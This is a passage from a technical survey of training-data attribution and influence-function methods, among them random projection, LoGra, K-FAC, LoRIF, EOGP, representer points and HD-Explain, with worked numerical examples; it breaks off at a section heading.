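Vitel and Chhabra also ran a test more relevant to explanation, though it measured retrieval rather than the effect of deleting examples. They used instruction datasets with several task categories and no flipped labels, and checked whether the scores ranked training examples from the query's own category highest. The early layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B did worse than later ones, and performance usually fell again in the last attention layers. The best results were generally around layers 20–24, later than the best layers for filtering.

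The choice of query can matter as well as the choice of layer. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring examples against a single query favours examples worded like the query, even when the user wants to explain a broader behaviour.

All the middle-layer comparisons above use language models. For image classifiers, Feldman and Zhang's result is a good reason to distrust scores from the last layer of a finished network, but it doesn't identify a better layer.

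## Can the cost be cut without leaving layers out?

One can compute the gradient across all layers for each example and then compress it into a shorter vector. Ranking the training examples requires only dot products between gradients, and a few thousand numbers per example can be enough to estimate these, even when the full gradient has many millions.

### Random projection

A simple way to shorten a gradient is to add up its entries with random signs. For example, the dot product of $u=(1,2)$ and $v=(3,1)$ is 5. With two plus signs, $u$ becomes 3 and $v$ becomes 4, and their product is 12. With a plus and a minus, $u$ becomes −1 and $v$ becomes 2, and their product is −2. The other two choices of signs give the same two products, so the average over all four is 5. Each product is the dot product, $1\times3+2\times1=5$, plus or minus the cross terms, $1\times1+2\times3=7$. The two signs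 are equally likely, so the cross terms cancel on average.

One random sum gives a very noisy estimate, so random projection uses $d$ of them. Let $G$ be a matrix with $d$ rows and $p$ columns, whose independent random entries have mean zero and variance $1/d$. On average $G^\top G$ is the identity matrix, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Gu)\cdot(Gv)\big]=u^\top\,\mathbb{E}[G^\top G]\,v=u\cdot v.$$

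Pruthi and colleagues propose this for TracIn, with normally distributed entries. The standard deviation of the estimate is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2\lVert v\rVert^2+(u\cdot v)^2}{d}},$$

so halving the error takes four times as many numbers. For two gradients that are almost at right angles, the error in their cosine similarity is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.016 for $d=4{,}096$. That is small for near-duplicates, whose similarity is close to 1. But in the news classifier that Yeh and colleagues studied, the average similarity in the first layer was only 0.035, about twice the error.

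*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) calculates that with 100,000 examples and 4,096 numbers for each, the error is very unlikely to exceed 0.21 for even one pair. The calculation assumes gradients of length one, so the 0.21 is an absolute error in cosine similarity, not 21% of the true value. Typical errors are much smaller, but this guarantee alone can't show that weakly similar gradients are ranked correctly.

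The matrix $G$ is itself a problem because it has $d\times p$ entries. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) calculate that projecting each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would take a 128 TB matrix. Multiplying a gradient by this matrix would usually take longer than the backward pass that produced the gradient.

### Projecting the two sides separately

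The rank-one identity solves this problem. For a fully connected layer, the gradient on one example is $ga^\top$, where $g$ is the output gradient and $a$ the activations. An appendix to the TracIn paper projects each vector with its own small random matrix, $G_1$ for $g$ and $G_2$ for $a$, and multiplies the results:

$$(G_1g)(G_2a)^\top .$$

The dot product of two such matrices is $(G_1g\cdot G_1g')(G_2a\cdot G_2a')$. Because $G_1$ and $G_2$ are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages, $(g\cdot g')(a\cdot a')$, which is the exact dot product of the two gradients. Each example's result also fits in a single vector, so it works with nearest-neighbour search software.

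For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, projecting each side to 64 numbers reduces the gradient to $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers. The two projection matrices have about 246,000 entries together, while a single matrix that projected the whole gradient to the same size would have 9.7 billion.

This saving increases the error. Suppose two examples have activations with a cosine similarity of 0.8 but output gradients at right angles, so their true similarity is zero. The two-sided estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.10, compared with 0.016 for a single matrix with 4,096 rows. Errors from different layers partly cancel in the total, but a two-sided projection still needs more numbers than a single matrix to reach the same accuracy.

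LoGra, by Choe and colleagues, applies the two-sided projection to all of a language model's linear layers. It projects the activations and output gradients at each token, multiplies them and sums the products, so it never builds the full gradient. The 128 TB matrix shrinks to about 1 GB. To implement this, LoGra attaches a small side branch to each layer. The branch projects the activations, passes them through a small matrix of zeros and projects them back up to the layer's output. Because the matrix is all zeros, the branch doesn't change the model's output. The matrix's ordinary gradient is exactly the projected gradient.

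### Why the inverse Hessian needs more than dot products

Influence functions also need the curvature. LoGra computes it from the projected gradients, which replaces the damped Hessian $H+\lambda I$ with a much smaller matrix. For a projection $P$, a query gradient $q$ and a training gradient $t$, the score is

$$(Pq)^\top(PHP^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}(Pt).$$

Preserving dot products on average doesn't make this score accurate. In the earlier example, the curvatures were 10 and 0.1, the query gradient was $(1,1)$, and the training gradients were $(2,0)$ for A and $(0,1)$ for B. The exact influence scores were 0.2 for A and 10 for B. Suppose we project everything to one number with random signs. If the signs match, the projected curvature is 10.1, and the scores are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. If they differ, the query's projection is zero and so are both scores. The averages are 0.2 for A and 0.1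 for B, which reverses the ranking. Averaging over more projections doesn't help, because the steep direction dominates the projected curvature each time, and the low curvature that made B important is lost.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, work out how many numbers the projection needs. Without damping, it needs at least as many as the rank of the curvature matrix. In a large network this is typically close to the number of training examples, so the projection would have to grow with the dataset. With damping $\lambda$, the requirement depends on the *effective dimension*

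$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda},$$

where $\mu_j$ are the curvatures in the different directions. A direction much steeper than $\lambda$ counts as about one, and a much flatter direction counts as almost nothing. If ten directions have a curvature of 100 and 990 have a curvature of 0.01, damping of 1 gives an effective dimension of about 20 instead of 1,000. The number of rows has to grow in proportion to $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of size $\varepsilon$. Stronger damping therefore makes compression easier, but it also moves the target closer to a plain dot product.

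Random projection adds another error for new queries. Part of a query's gradient may be at right angles to every training gradient. This part doesn't affect the exact score, but the projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient. Hu and colleagues show that this error falls with the square root of the projection size.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Another approach simplifies the curvature without shortening the gradients. *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 for training networks, does this in two steps.

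K-FAC first ignores the curvature between different layers, which leaves one square block per layer. For a linear layer, the block is the average over the data of $(aa^\top)\otimes(gg^\top)$. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, a large matrix that contains every product of an entry of one matrix with an entry of the other. K-FAC then replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

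$$\mathbb{E}\big[(aa^\top)\otimes(gg^\top)\big]\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

To match the Gauss–Newton Hessian, $g$ here uses labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. Ignoring damping, applying the inverse to a gradient matrix $V$ therefore takes two ordinary matrix multiplications, $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. For the GPT-2 layer above, the full block would take 22 TB to store, while $A$ and $S$ take about 40 MB together. At ten trillion operations per second, inverting the full block would take about 15 days, while inverting the two small matrices takes a few milliseconds.

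The second step is exact only if the sizes of the activations $a$ and output gradients $g$ are unrelated. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, with $a^2=4$ and $g^2=0$ on one example and $a^2=0$ and $g^2=4$ on another. The average of $a^2g^2$ is zero, so the true curvature is zero, but K-FAC multiplies the two separate averages and gives $2\times2=4$.

*Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC* (EK-FAC) corrects part of this error. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds, the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$, but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the mean square of the gradients' components in that direction. To apply the damped inverse, EK-FAC rotates a gradient into these directions, divides each coordinate by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotates back. Storing the corrected curvatures takes only one number per parameter.

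EK-FAC makes the inverse practical to compute, but it doesn't shorten the training gradients, so it has to recompute them for each batch of queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU-hours to score a billion tokens of text for 256 queries to an 8-billion-parameter model. LoGra compared pairs of examples almost 6,500 times as fast, which would reduce this to less than two GPU-hours. Storing the projected gradients beforehand takes about 59 hours and 3.5 TB, but only has to be done once. The speed-up also depends on handling 256 queries together, and with four at a time LoGra was about 130 times as fast as EK-FAC.

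LoGra can also project onto K-FAC's main directions instead of random ones. In Choe and colleagues' tests, this improved results for two small image classifiers but not for GPT-2. Nautival later found that random directions worked slightly better on a small transformer.

### LoRIF

The accuracy of projected influence functions depends heavily on how many numbers they keep. Li and colleagues tested LoGra on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and found that its linear datamodeling score (LDS) rose from 0.14 to 0.31 as the stored gradients grew from 36 to 575 GiB. Their own method, LoRIF, compresses the projected gradients a second time, which leaves room for a larger projection.

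For each training example and layer, the projected gradient is a matrix with $d_2$ rows and $d_1$ columns. LoRIF approximates it by $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have $c$ columns each, and stores only $u$ and $v$. In the GPT-2 layer above, shrinking each side by a factor of four gives a $768\times192$ matrix, which has 147,456 entries, while LoRIF with $c=1$ stores $768+192=960$ numbers.

The gradient from a single token has rank one, so this step loses nothing. The gradient for a longer text is a sum over many tokens, and one pair of vectors can miss most of it. One pair captured 30–38% of the squared length of the projected gradients in GPT-2 small and 55–74% in Apertus-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

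LoRIF also simplifies the inverse Hessian. It places the projected gradients of all the training examples in one matrix per layer and uses a *truncated singular value decomposition* (SVD) to find the $r$ directions in which they are largest. Let $v_j$ be such a direction and $\sigma_j$ its singular value, so that its curvature is $\sigma_j^2$. LoRIF treats the curvature in all other directions as zero. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, then gives the score

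$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,q\cdot t-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\lambda(\lambda+\sigma_j^2)}\,(v_j\cdot q)(v_j\cdot t).$$

This is the plain dot product minus a correction for each steep direction. The correction reduces the weight of direction $v_j$ from $1/\lambda$ to $1/(\lambda+\sigma_j^2)$, the same weight the damped inverse gives it. With 147,456 numbers per gradient and $r=4{,}096$, storing the directions takes 2.4 GB, while the full matrix would take 87 GB. But every discarded direction gets the maximum weight of $1/\lambda$, even if it has some curvature. Li and colleagues' public code now includes an option to correct for this.

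LoGra took 211 seconds in the earlier timing test, 96% of it to load gradients. Storing one pair of vectors per layer reduced the total to 11 seconds, and adding the SVD reduced it to 7. But at the projection size used for both methods in this test, storing only one pair of vectors also reduced accuracy, lowering the LDS from 0.31 to 0.19 even without the SVD.

The next table is a fairer comparison, because it groups settings with similar accuracy. The times are for 487 queries.

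| Method | LDS | Stored gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 s |
| LoGra | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | None | 20 hours |

LoRIF saves a lot of time and space when moderate accuracy is enough. At its highest accuracy, it took more time than LoGra, used almost as much space, and was still less accurate than EK-FAC.

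Li and colleagues also used two much larger models, OLMo-3-7B with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and Apertus-70B with 3.8 million. They couldn't retrain these models, so, like Chang and colleagues, they used one extra training step, here on the highest-ranked examples together. The table gives the resulting increase in the probability of the model's answer and the times for 1,000 queries.

| Model | Method | Increase | Stored gradients | Time |
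|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| | LoRIF, small | 0.50% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| | LoRIF, large | 0.99% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| | LoRIF, small | 0.26% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| | LoRIF, large | 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

The largest reduction in storage, up to 20 times, was on the 7-billion-parameter model. On the 70-billion-parameter model, storage fell by at most about five times, though the results were better than LoGra's.

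### EOGP: one bit per number

Heo and colleagues start by asking which numbers to keep when nobody knows the future queries. They split the damped inverse Hessian evenly between the two gradients:

$$q^\top H_\lambda^{-1}t=\big(H_\lambda^{-1/2}q\big)\cdot\big(H_\lambda^{-1/2}t\big).$$

After this rescaling, influence is an ordinary dot product. They prove that, if one can store only $k$ coordinates, the best choice is the $k$ directions in which the rescaled training gradients are largest, which *principal component analysis* (PCA) finds. "Best" here means the smallest squared error, taking the worst query for each training example and averaging over the examples.

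PCA on full gradients would take far too much computation, so their method, *eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection* (EOGP), approximates it layer by layer:

1. EK-FAC supplies the directions and their curvatures. EOGP keeps those with the highest curvature, up to 262,144 per layer in the larger models, and divides each coordinate by the square root of its curvature plus $\lambda$.
2. PCA on a sample of training gradients reduces these coordinates further, for instance to 2,048. This corrects for correlations that EK-FAC ignores.
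3. EOGP stores only the sign of each remaining coordinate, which takes one bit, and the average absolute size of all the layer's coordinates.

Suppose the coordinates are $(0.9,-0.4,0.2,-0.5)$. EOGP stores the signs $(+,-,+,-)$ and the average size, 0.5. The query keeps its exact coordinates, say $(1,-1,0.5,0.2)$. The exact dot product is 1.3 and the estimate is $0.5\times(1+1+0.5-0.2)=1.15$. Each coordinate is less precise, but the same space holds 16 times as many coordinates as it would in the usual 16-bit format.

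Heo and colleagues tested EOGP on GPT-2 against LoGra, LoRIF and GraSS, which first discards a random selection of the gradient's entries. EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 KB per training example than any of the other methods had with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, its LDS came close to that of K-FAC influence functions that used uncompressed gradients. The comparison with LoRIF may be somewhat unfair, because Heo and colleagues used their own version of it with only 256 curvature directions, while Li and colleagues used 2,048 to 16,384 for the GPT-2 results above.

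The 162 MB that Heo and colleagues give for an uncompressed gradient covers only the linear layers in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model, which hold about 85 million of GPT-2's 124 million parameters. It leaves out the word embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation parameters. EOGP therefore avoids relying on one or a few layers, but it still omits the word embeddings, which worked well in Yeh and colleagues' deletion tests. The omitted share of parameters is much smaller in large models.

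Heo and colleagues checked how well the compressed scores reproduced EK-FAC's ranking of 1,000 training examples for OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. EOGP, using less than 16 KB per example, was competitive with the other methods using over 100 times as much. On GPT-2, settings that agreed more closely with EK-FAC's top 20 also tended to have a higher LDS (rank correlation 0.95). This supports using EK-FAC as a reference for larger models, where retraining is impractical, but such a test can't identify a method that is better than EK-FAC.

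The storage per example also excludes the PCA matrices, which all the examples share. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 2,048 coordinates per layer take 116 KB per example, compared with 62.4 GB for the uncompressed gradient. The PCA matrices take another 481 GB, four times as much as the compressed gradients of a million examples. With 256 coordinates per layer, the matrices shrink to about 60 GB.

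### Avoiding the extra backward passes

Compression saves storage and reading time, but the program still has to run every training example forwards and backwards through the network at least once. For Apertus-70B, this took Li and colleagues 180 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, almost regardless of how strongly they compressed the gradients.

Nautival's system, Traceprop, avoids the extra pass by recording gradients during training. Training already computes the activations and output gradients of each example and normally discards them. Traceprop projects both, stores their product and uses the same vectors to build small versions of the K-FAC matrices. This added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. LoGra's software added 10.7% and 27.0% when it also ran during training.

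Traceprop has to be installed before training starts, so it can't explain a model that somebody else has already trained. It also computes each stored gradient with the parameters as they were when training used the example, not with those of the finished model. In a single comparison, this did not reduce accuracy. The timings come only from fine-tuning with LoRA. Nautival could show Traceprop matching LoGra's accuracy only on a small transformer, with LDS values of 0.641 and 0.639. On a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, no method's LDS rose above about 0.07, which is too close to noise for a useful comparison.

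Yang, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation*, avoid most of the backward pass. The dot product of two gradients over all $L$ layers is roughly

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}(a_l\cdot a'_l)(g_l\cdot g'_l),$$

where $a_l$ and $g_l$ are the activations entering layer $l$ and the gradient at its output. Layer-aware influence keeps the activations from every layer but replaces all the output gradients with those of the last layer:

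$$\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L}a_l\cdot a'_l\Big)(g_L\cdot g'_L).$$

A forward pass is then enough, as with last-layer scores. Yang and colleagues argue that the simpler score can also be more accurate, because gradients pick up noise as they pass back through the layers. They tested this while training a language model with 125 million parameters. At each of 100 checkpoints, they compared the scores of 16 examples with their *Shapley values*, which average what each example contributes when added to different subsets of the others. The mean correlation was 0.96 for layer-aware influence and 0.90 for the version that uses gradients from every layer.

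That test measured contributions within a batch of 16, so it provides little evidence about how well the method explains a finished model's predictions. The method was designed to discard harmful examples during training, and it requires a set of validation examples and their stored activations from every layer. In a classifier, it also usually counts every training example with the query's label as a proponent, a weakness it shares with last-layer scores.

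*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) replaces most of the gradient computations with a small text encoder. The method computes gradients for a sample of training examples and queries, then trains the encoder so that the similarity of two texts' embeddings approximates the cosine similarity of their gradients. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the 68-million-parameter encoder scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGra, and 18 times as fast as LoGra run on a substitute model with 1.7 billion parameters.

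In one test, 66 toxic examples were hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Influcoder ranked them almost as well as LESS, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.646 compared with 0.659, where 1 is perfect. It took about six minutes including set-up, while LESS took 80. Influcoder must be trained on some gradients from the target model, and its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. It also approximates only gradient similarity, which omits the inverse Hessian used in influence functions.

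Some researchers leave out layers even when they compress gradients, to save computation. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleLoRIF, a method for finding fine-tuning examples that look harmless but weaken a model's safety. It stores the same pairs of vectors as LoRIF but drops the curvature correction and uses only the last four transformer blocks. The backward pass can then stop after those four blocks, which cut computing time by about 92%. The method processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Removing the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses reduced the success rate of an automated attack on the fine-tuned models by up to 22%.

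Reddy and colleagues chose the number of blocks by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which mathematics questions a model would newly get right after training. Four blocks did better than two, and six or eight added little. They used the last blocks because the backward pass reaches those first, and in this test they did not compare them with the same number of blocks from the middle of the network.

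## How can an explainer use the model without perturbing its parameters?

For each input, a trained network produces a representation in every layer and a probability for each class, and a backward pass gives the derivatives of those probabilities with respect to the input. An explainer can compare the query with the training examples on any of these quantities without changing the parameters.

### Nearest neighbours

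The simplest explainer that leaves the parameters alone shows the training examples whose representations are closest to the query's. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) credits this method to a 1999 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, and compares it to the way doctors cite earlier cases to support a treatment. The explainer runs each training example through the network once and stores its representation, which is 512 numbers for the last hidden layer of ResNet-18.

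The user has to choose a layer. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) looked for the layer whose nearest neighbours best reproduce the network's predictions. For 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, they found the nearest training image by cosine distance and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the labels matched for 33% of the images at the first layer, 76% after the main convolutional blocks and 88% at the last layer. On MNIST, the figure rose from 96% to 99.8%.

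It is unsurprising that the last layer agrees with the network most often, because training pushes that layer to separate the classes. A layer that placed all frogs at a single point would agree with the network perfectly, but its choice among the frogs would be arbitrary. Even at the last layer, about one in eight CIFAR-10 images had a nearest neighbour whose label differed from the network's prediction.

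The measure of similarity matters too. Suppose the query's representation is $(1,1)$, and one training example has the same representation while another has $(5,0)$. Distance and cosine similarity both rank the identical example first, but the dot product ranks the other first (5 versus 2) because its vector is longer. Hanawa and colleagues found that the dot product of last-hidden-layer representations failed the model randomization test, while distance and cosine similarity passed.

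Nearest-neighbour search also ignores the last layer's weights, so two representations can be far apart mainly because of activations that hardly affect the output. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this mismatch by replacing the network's final step. Their method, EBE-DNN, takes a representation from the network and predicts from the nearest training examples. If the query has five neighbours with equal votes, four of them frogs and one a cat, the predicted probability of "frog" is 0.8 and each neighbour has a weight of 0.2. Dong and colleagues report that a few examples can account for a prediction without loss of accuracy. The explanation is exact for the new classifier, but that classifier may disagree with the original network on some inputs.

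### Representer points

Representer point selection keeps a linear last layer but retrains it, so that its output becomes a sum with one term per training example. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derive the sum from a penalty on large weights, known as an L2 penalty. Let $W$ be the last layer's weights, $h_i$ the last-hidden-layer representation of training example $i$, and $g_i$ its output gradient. With the earlier layers fixed, the new layer minimises

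$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,W)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

At the minimum, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero. The rank-one identity gives each example's part of that gradient as $g_ih_i^\top$, so

$$\frac1n\sum_i g_ih_i^\top+2\lambda W=0,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad W=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_i g_ih_i^\top .$$

Multiplying by the query's representation $h_t$ gives the class scores, the numbers that the network turns into probabilities:

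$$Wh_t=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,(h_i\cdot h_t),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{g_i}{2\lambda n}.$$

Each training example contributes its similarity to the query, multiplied by a weight $\alpha_i$ that has one entry per class. Suppose $2\lambda n=20$ and a training image of a frog has an output gradient of $(-0.3,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ for frog, cat and deer. If its similarity to the query is 49, it adds 0.74 to the query's frog score and subtracts 0.49 from the cat score and 0.25 from the deer score. A cat image with the same similarity and a gradient of $(0.3,\,-0.4,\,0.1)$ subtracts 0.74 from the frog score.

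Yeh and colleagues call examples that raise a class score *excitatory* and those that lower it *inhibitory*. In one of their cases, a model labelled an antelope as a deer. The most inhibitory examples for the antelope class included training images that showed an antelope beside another animal but were labelled as the other animal. These images had taught the model to lower the antelope score for pictures that contained an antelope.

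The terms add up to the output, but they don't predict the effect of removing an example. Removing one would move the minimum and change the weights of all the other examples.

Few networks have both this penalty and a last layer trained exactly to the minimum. Yeh and colleagues therefore retrain the last layer to imitate the original network, using the network's predicted probabilities as targets instead of the true labels. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, retraining took less than a minute, and the new probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the old ones on both training and test images. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) nevertheless suggests that the method could count as intrinsic, because it needs a model with a penalised last layer.

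### The objection and the reply

Agreement between the two networks' outputs is not enough to determine which examples deserve credit, because a different penalty can produce a different pattern of weights. When the original probabilities are the targets, $g_i$ is the new layer's probabilities minus the original ones. The weight $\alpha_i$ therefore measures how far the penalty has pulled the new layer away from the original on example $i$.

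Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) showed in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* that changing the penalty can change the explanation. They explained one CIFAR-10 image with four penalties between 0.00001 and 0.1. None of the top three training images under the weakest penalty appeared in the top three under any other. The original network stayed the same throughout, so it is hard to call such a list an explanation of it.

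They also object that the ranking hardly depends on small differences between queries. With the penalty fixed, four test images with the same predicted class all received the same three training images in the same order, because the ranking depended almost entirely on the product of an example's weight and its representation. Last-layer TracIn tends to produce repetitive lists for a similar reason.

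Their alternative, RPS-LJE, keeps the original weights $W$. It takes one small step that raises the training loss, which leads to nearby weights $W'$. The average gradient at $W$ is roughly zero, so a straight-line approximation between the two points gives

$$W\approx W'-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,W').$$

The original weights are now a sum over training examples, without any penalty. Multiplying by $h_t$ and dividing the $W'$ part equally gives example $i$ the contribution

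$$\frac1n W'h_t-\frac1n\big[H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,W')\big]h_t .$$

The $W'h_t$ part is the same for every training example, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest is the influence-function estimate of how far the query's class scores would fall if example $i$ were missing, computed at $W'$ instead of $W$. RPS-LJE therefore addresses the objection by reintroducing the inverse Hessian and, with it, a parameter shift. Sui and colleagues note the resemblance to influence functions and use it to explain why the two methods gave similar explanations for images.

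RPS-LJE fixed both problems in the paper's demonstration. The four test images received different lists, and each image's list stayed the same when the size of the small step varied by a factor of 20. In a search for wrong labels, RPS-LJE did up to 3% better than the original representer points.

### Stein's identity

HD-Explain keeps the original model and also avoids the parameter shift. Its mathematics comes from the statistical problem of deciding whether a set of data could have come from a given distribution.

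Take a smooth probability density $p$ on the number line. Its *score function* is $s(x)=\frac{d}{dx}\log p(x)$, which is unrelated to the scores that explainers give to examples. Let $\varphi$ be any smooth test function for which the product $\varphi p$ vanishes at both ends of the line. Stein's identity states that

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[s(x)\varphi(x)+\varphi'(x)\big]=0.$$

Because $s=p'/p$, the left side is the integral of $p'\varphi+p\varphi'$. The integrand is the derivative of $\varphi p$, so the integral is the difference between the values of $\varphi p$ at the two ends, and both values are zero.

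For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the score function is $-x$. With the test function $\varphi(x)=x$, the identity implies that $1-x^2$ averages zero. If the data have mean 0 but variance 4, the average is $1-4=-3$, which reveals the mismatch. But a single test function can miss a difference. If half the data equal 1 and half equal −1, the average is again zero, although the data are not normal.

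The *Stein discrepancy* is therefore the largest violation that any function in a chosen set can produce. Searching such a set is usually too hard. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, make it easy by building the set from a *kernel*, a similarity function $k(a,b)$ that equals the dot product of two lists of features:

$$k(a,b)=\sum_j e_j(a)\,e_j(b).$$

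If the test functions are combinations of these features, with a limit on their total size, the largest violation has a simple formula. Its square is the sum of the squared violations of the individual features. For data from a distribution $q$, this is

$$\sum_j\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[s(x)e_j(x)+e_j'(x)\big]\Big)^2 .$$

The square of an average equals the average product of two independent draws. The squared discrepancy is therefore the average, over pairs of data points $a$ and $b$, of

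$$\kappa(a,b)=\sum_j\big[s(a)e_j(a)+e_j'(a)\big]\big[s(b)e_j(b)+e_j'(b)\big].$$

This is the *Stein kernel*. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and the features add up to $k$ and its derivatives. When $a$ and $b$ are vectors with $D$ entries, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the gradients of $\log p$ at those points, the result is

$$\kappa(a,b)=k(a,b)\,s_a\cdot s_b+s_a\cdot\nabla_b k+s_b\cdot\nabla_a k+\sum_{j=1}^D\frac{\partial^2k}{\partial a_j\,\partial b_j}.$$

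Liu and colleagues wanted to test models whose probabilities are known only up to a constant factor. The factor disappears in the derivative of the log probability, so $\kappa$ can be computed without it. They also prove that, for suitable kernels and under mild conditions, the discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

### From the discrepancy to a ranking

Sarvmaili and colleagues use the Stein kernel itself, not its average. They treat $\kappa(a,b)$ as the similarity of examples $a$ and $b$ under the trained model and rank training examples by it.

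To compute it, they need a density over complete examples $(x,y)$. A classifier supplies only the probability of a label given an input, which covers one part of

$$\log P(x,y)=\log P(y\mid x)+\log P(x).$$

They assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, so the derivative of $\log P(x)$ is zero. They then write the label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and treat its entries as continuous. If $f(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $\log P(y\mid x)$ equals $y\cdot\log f(x)$, and its derivative with respect to $y$ is $\log f(x)$. The *score vector* joins the two derivatives:

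$$s=\big[\nabla_x\log f(x)_y,\ \log f(x)\big].$$

The first part describes how each pixel affects the log-probability of the label. The second lists the log-probabilities of all the classes.

HD-Explain computes and stores these vectors for the training set. For each query, it computes the score vector for the predicted label with one forward and one backward pass, then returns the training examples with the highest values of $\kappa$.

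A CIFAR-10 score vector has 3,082 numbers, compared with 522 for a factored last-layer gradient. The gap grows with image size. For the $128\times128$ medical images that Sarvmaili and colleagues also used, a score vector has over 49,000 numbers, while the last hidden layer still has 512. The kernel also needs the images, which the training set already contains.

### The linear kernel worked by hand

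The kernel with the simplest formula is the ordinary dot product, $k(a,b)=a\cdot b$. Its gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, and its gradient with respect to $b$ is $a$. Each of the $D$ mixed second derivatives equals 1. Substituting these into the four terms gives

$$\kappa(a,b)=D+(a\cdot b)(s_a\cdot s_b)+a\cdot s_a+b\cdot s_b .$$

Let $a$ be the query and $b$ a training example. The constant $D$ and the term $a\cdot s_a$ are the same for every training example, so they don't affect the ranking. $D$ doesn't depend on the model or either example, while $a\cdot s_a$ depends on the model and the query. The term $b\cdot s_b$ doesn't depend on the query, so it gives each training example a fixed bonus or penalty. Part of this term is $\log f(x_b)_{y_b}$, which is minus the example's loss and so favours examples that the model fits well. Only $(a\cdot b)(s_a\cdot s_b)$ compares the training example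 with the query.

Consider a model with one input $x$ and two classes, in which the probability of class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The input and the two label entries give $D=3$. The query has $x=2$, and the model predicts class 1 with probability 0.88. The query's complete vector is $a=(2,1,0)$, and its score vector is $s_a=(0.12,\,-0.13,\,-2.13)$. The table compares four training examples. Its last column uses the *RBF kernel*, $k(a,b)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2)$, with $\gamma=\frac12$.

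| Training example | $a\cdot b$ | $s_a\cdot s_b$ | $\kappa$, linear kernel | $\kappa$, RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=2$, class 1 (same as the query) | 5 | 4.55 | 26.0 | 7.6 |
| $x=1$, class 1 | 3 | 2.87 | 11.7 | 2.9 |
| $x=4$, class 1 | 9 | 8.55 | 80.1 | 1.0 |
| $x=-3$, class 2 | −6 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

With the linear kernel, the example at $x=4$ scores three times as high as an exact copy of the query. Its input vector is longer, and so is its score vector, because the model is more certain about it. The RBF kernel, HD-Explain's default, puts the copy first. For that kernel, the four terms combine into

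$$\kappa(a,b)=k(a,b)\Big[s_a\cdot s_b+2\gamma(a-b)\cdot(s_a-s_b)+2\gamma D-4\gamma^2\lVert a-b\rVert^2\Big].$$

The factor $k(a,b)$ multiplies every term, so a training image that is far from the query in raw pixels scores close to zero even if the model treats the two alike. The last two terms in the brackets don't involve the model, but they can decide the ranking when the score vectors have a small dot product. An appendix to the HD-Explain paper gives only $2\gamma D$ for these terms, omitting the part that depends on distance. Sarvmaili and colleagues observed that the method's top choices shared the query's colours, background and object position, and that weaker matches seemed to depend more on RBF similarity than on the model.

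### The effect of logarithms

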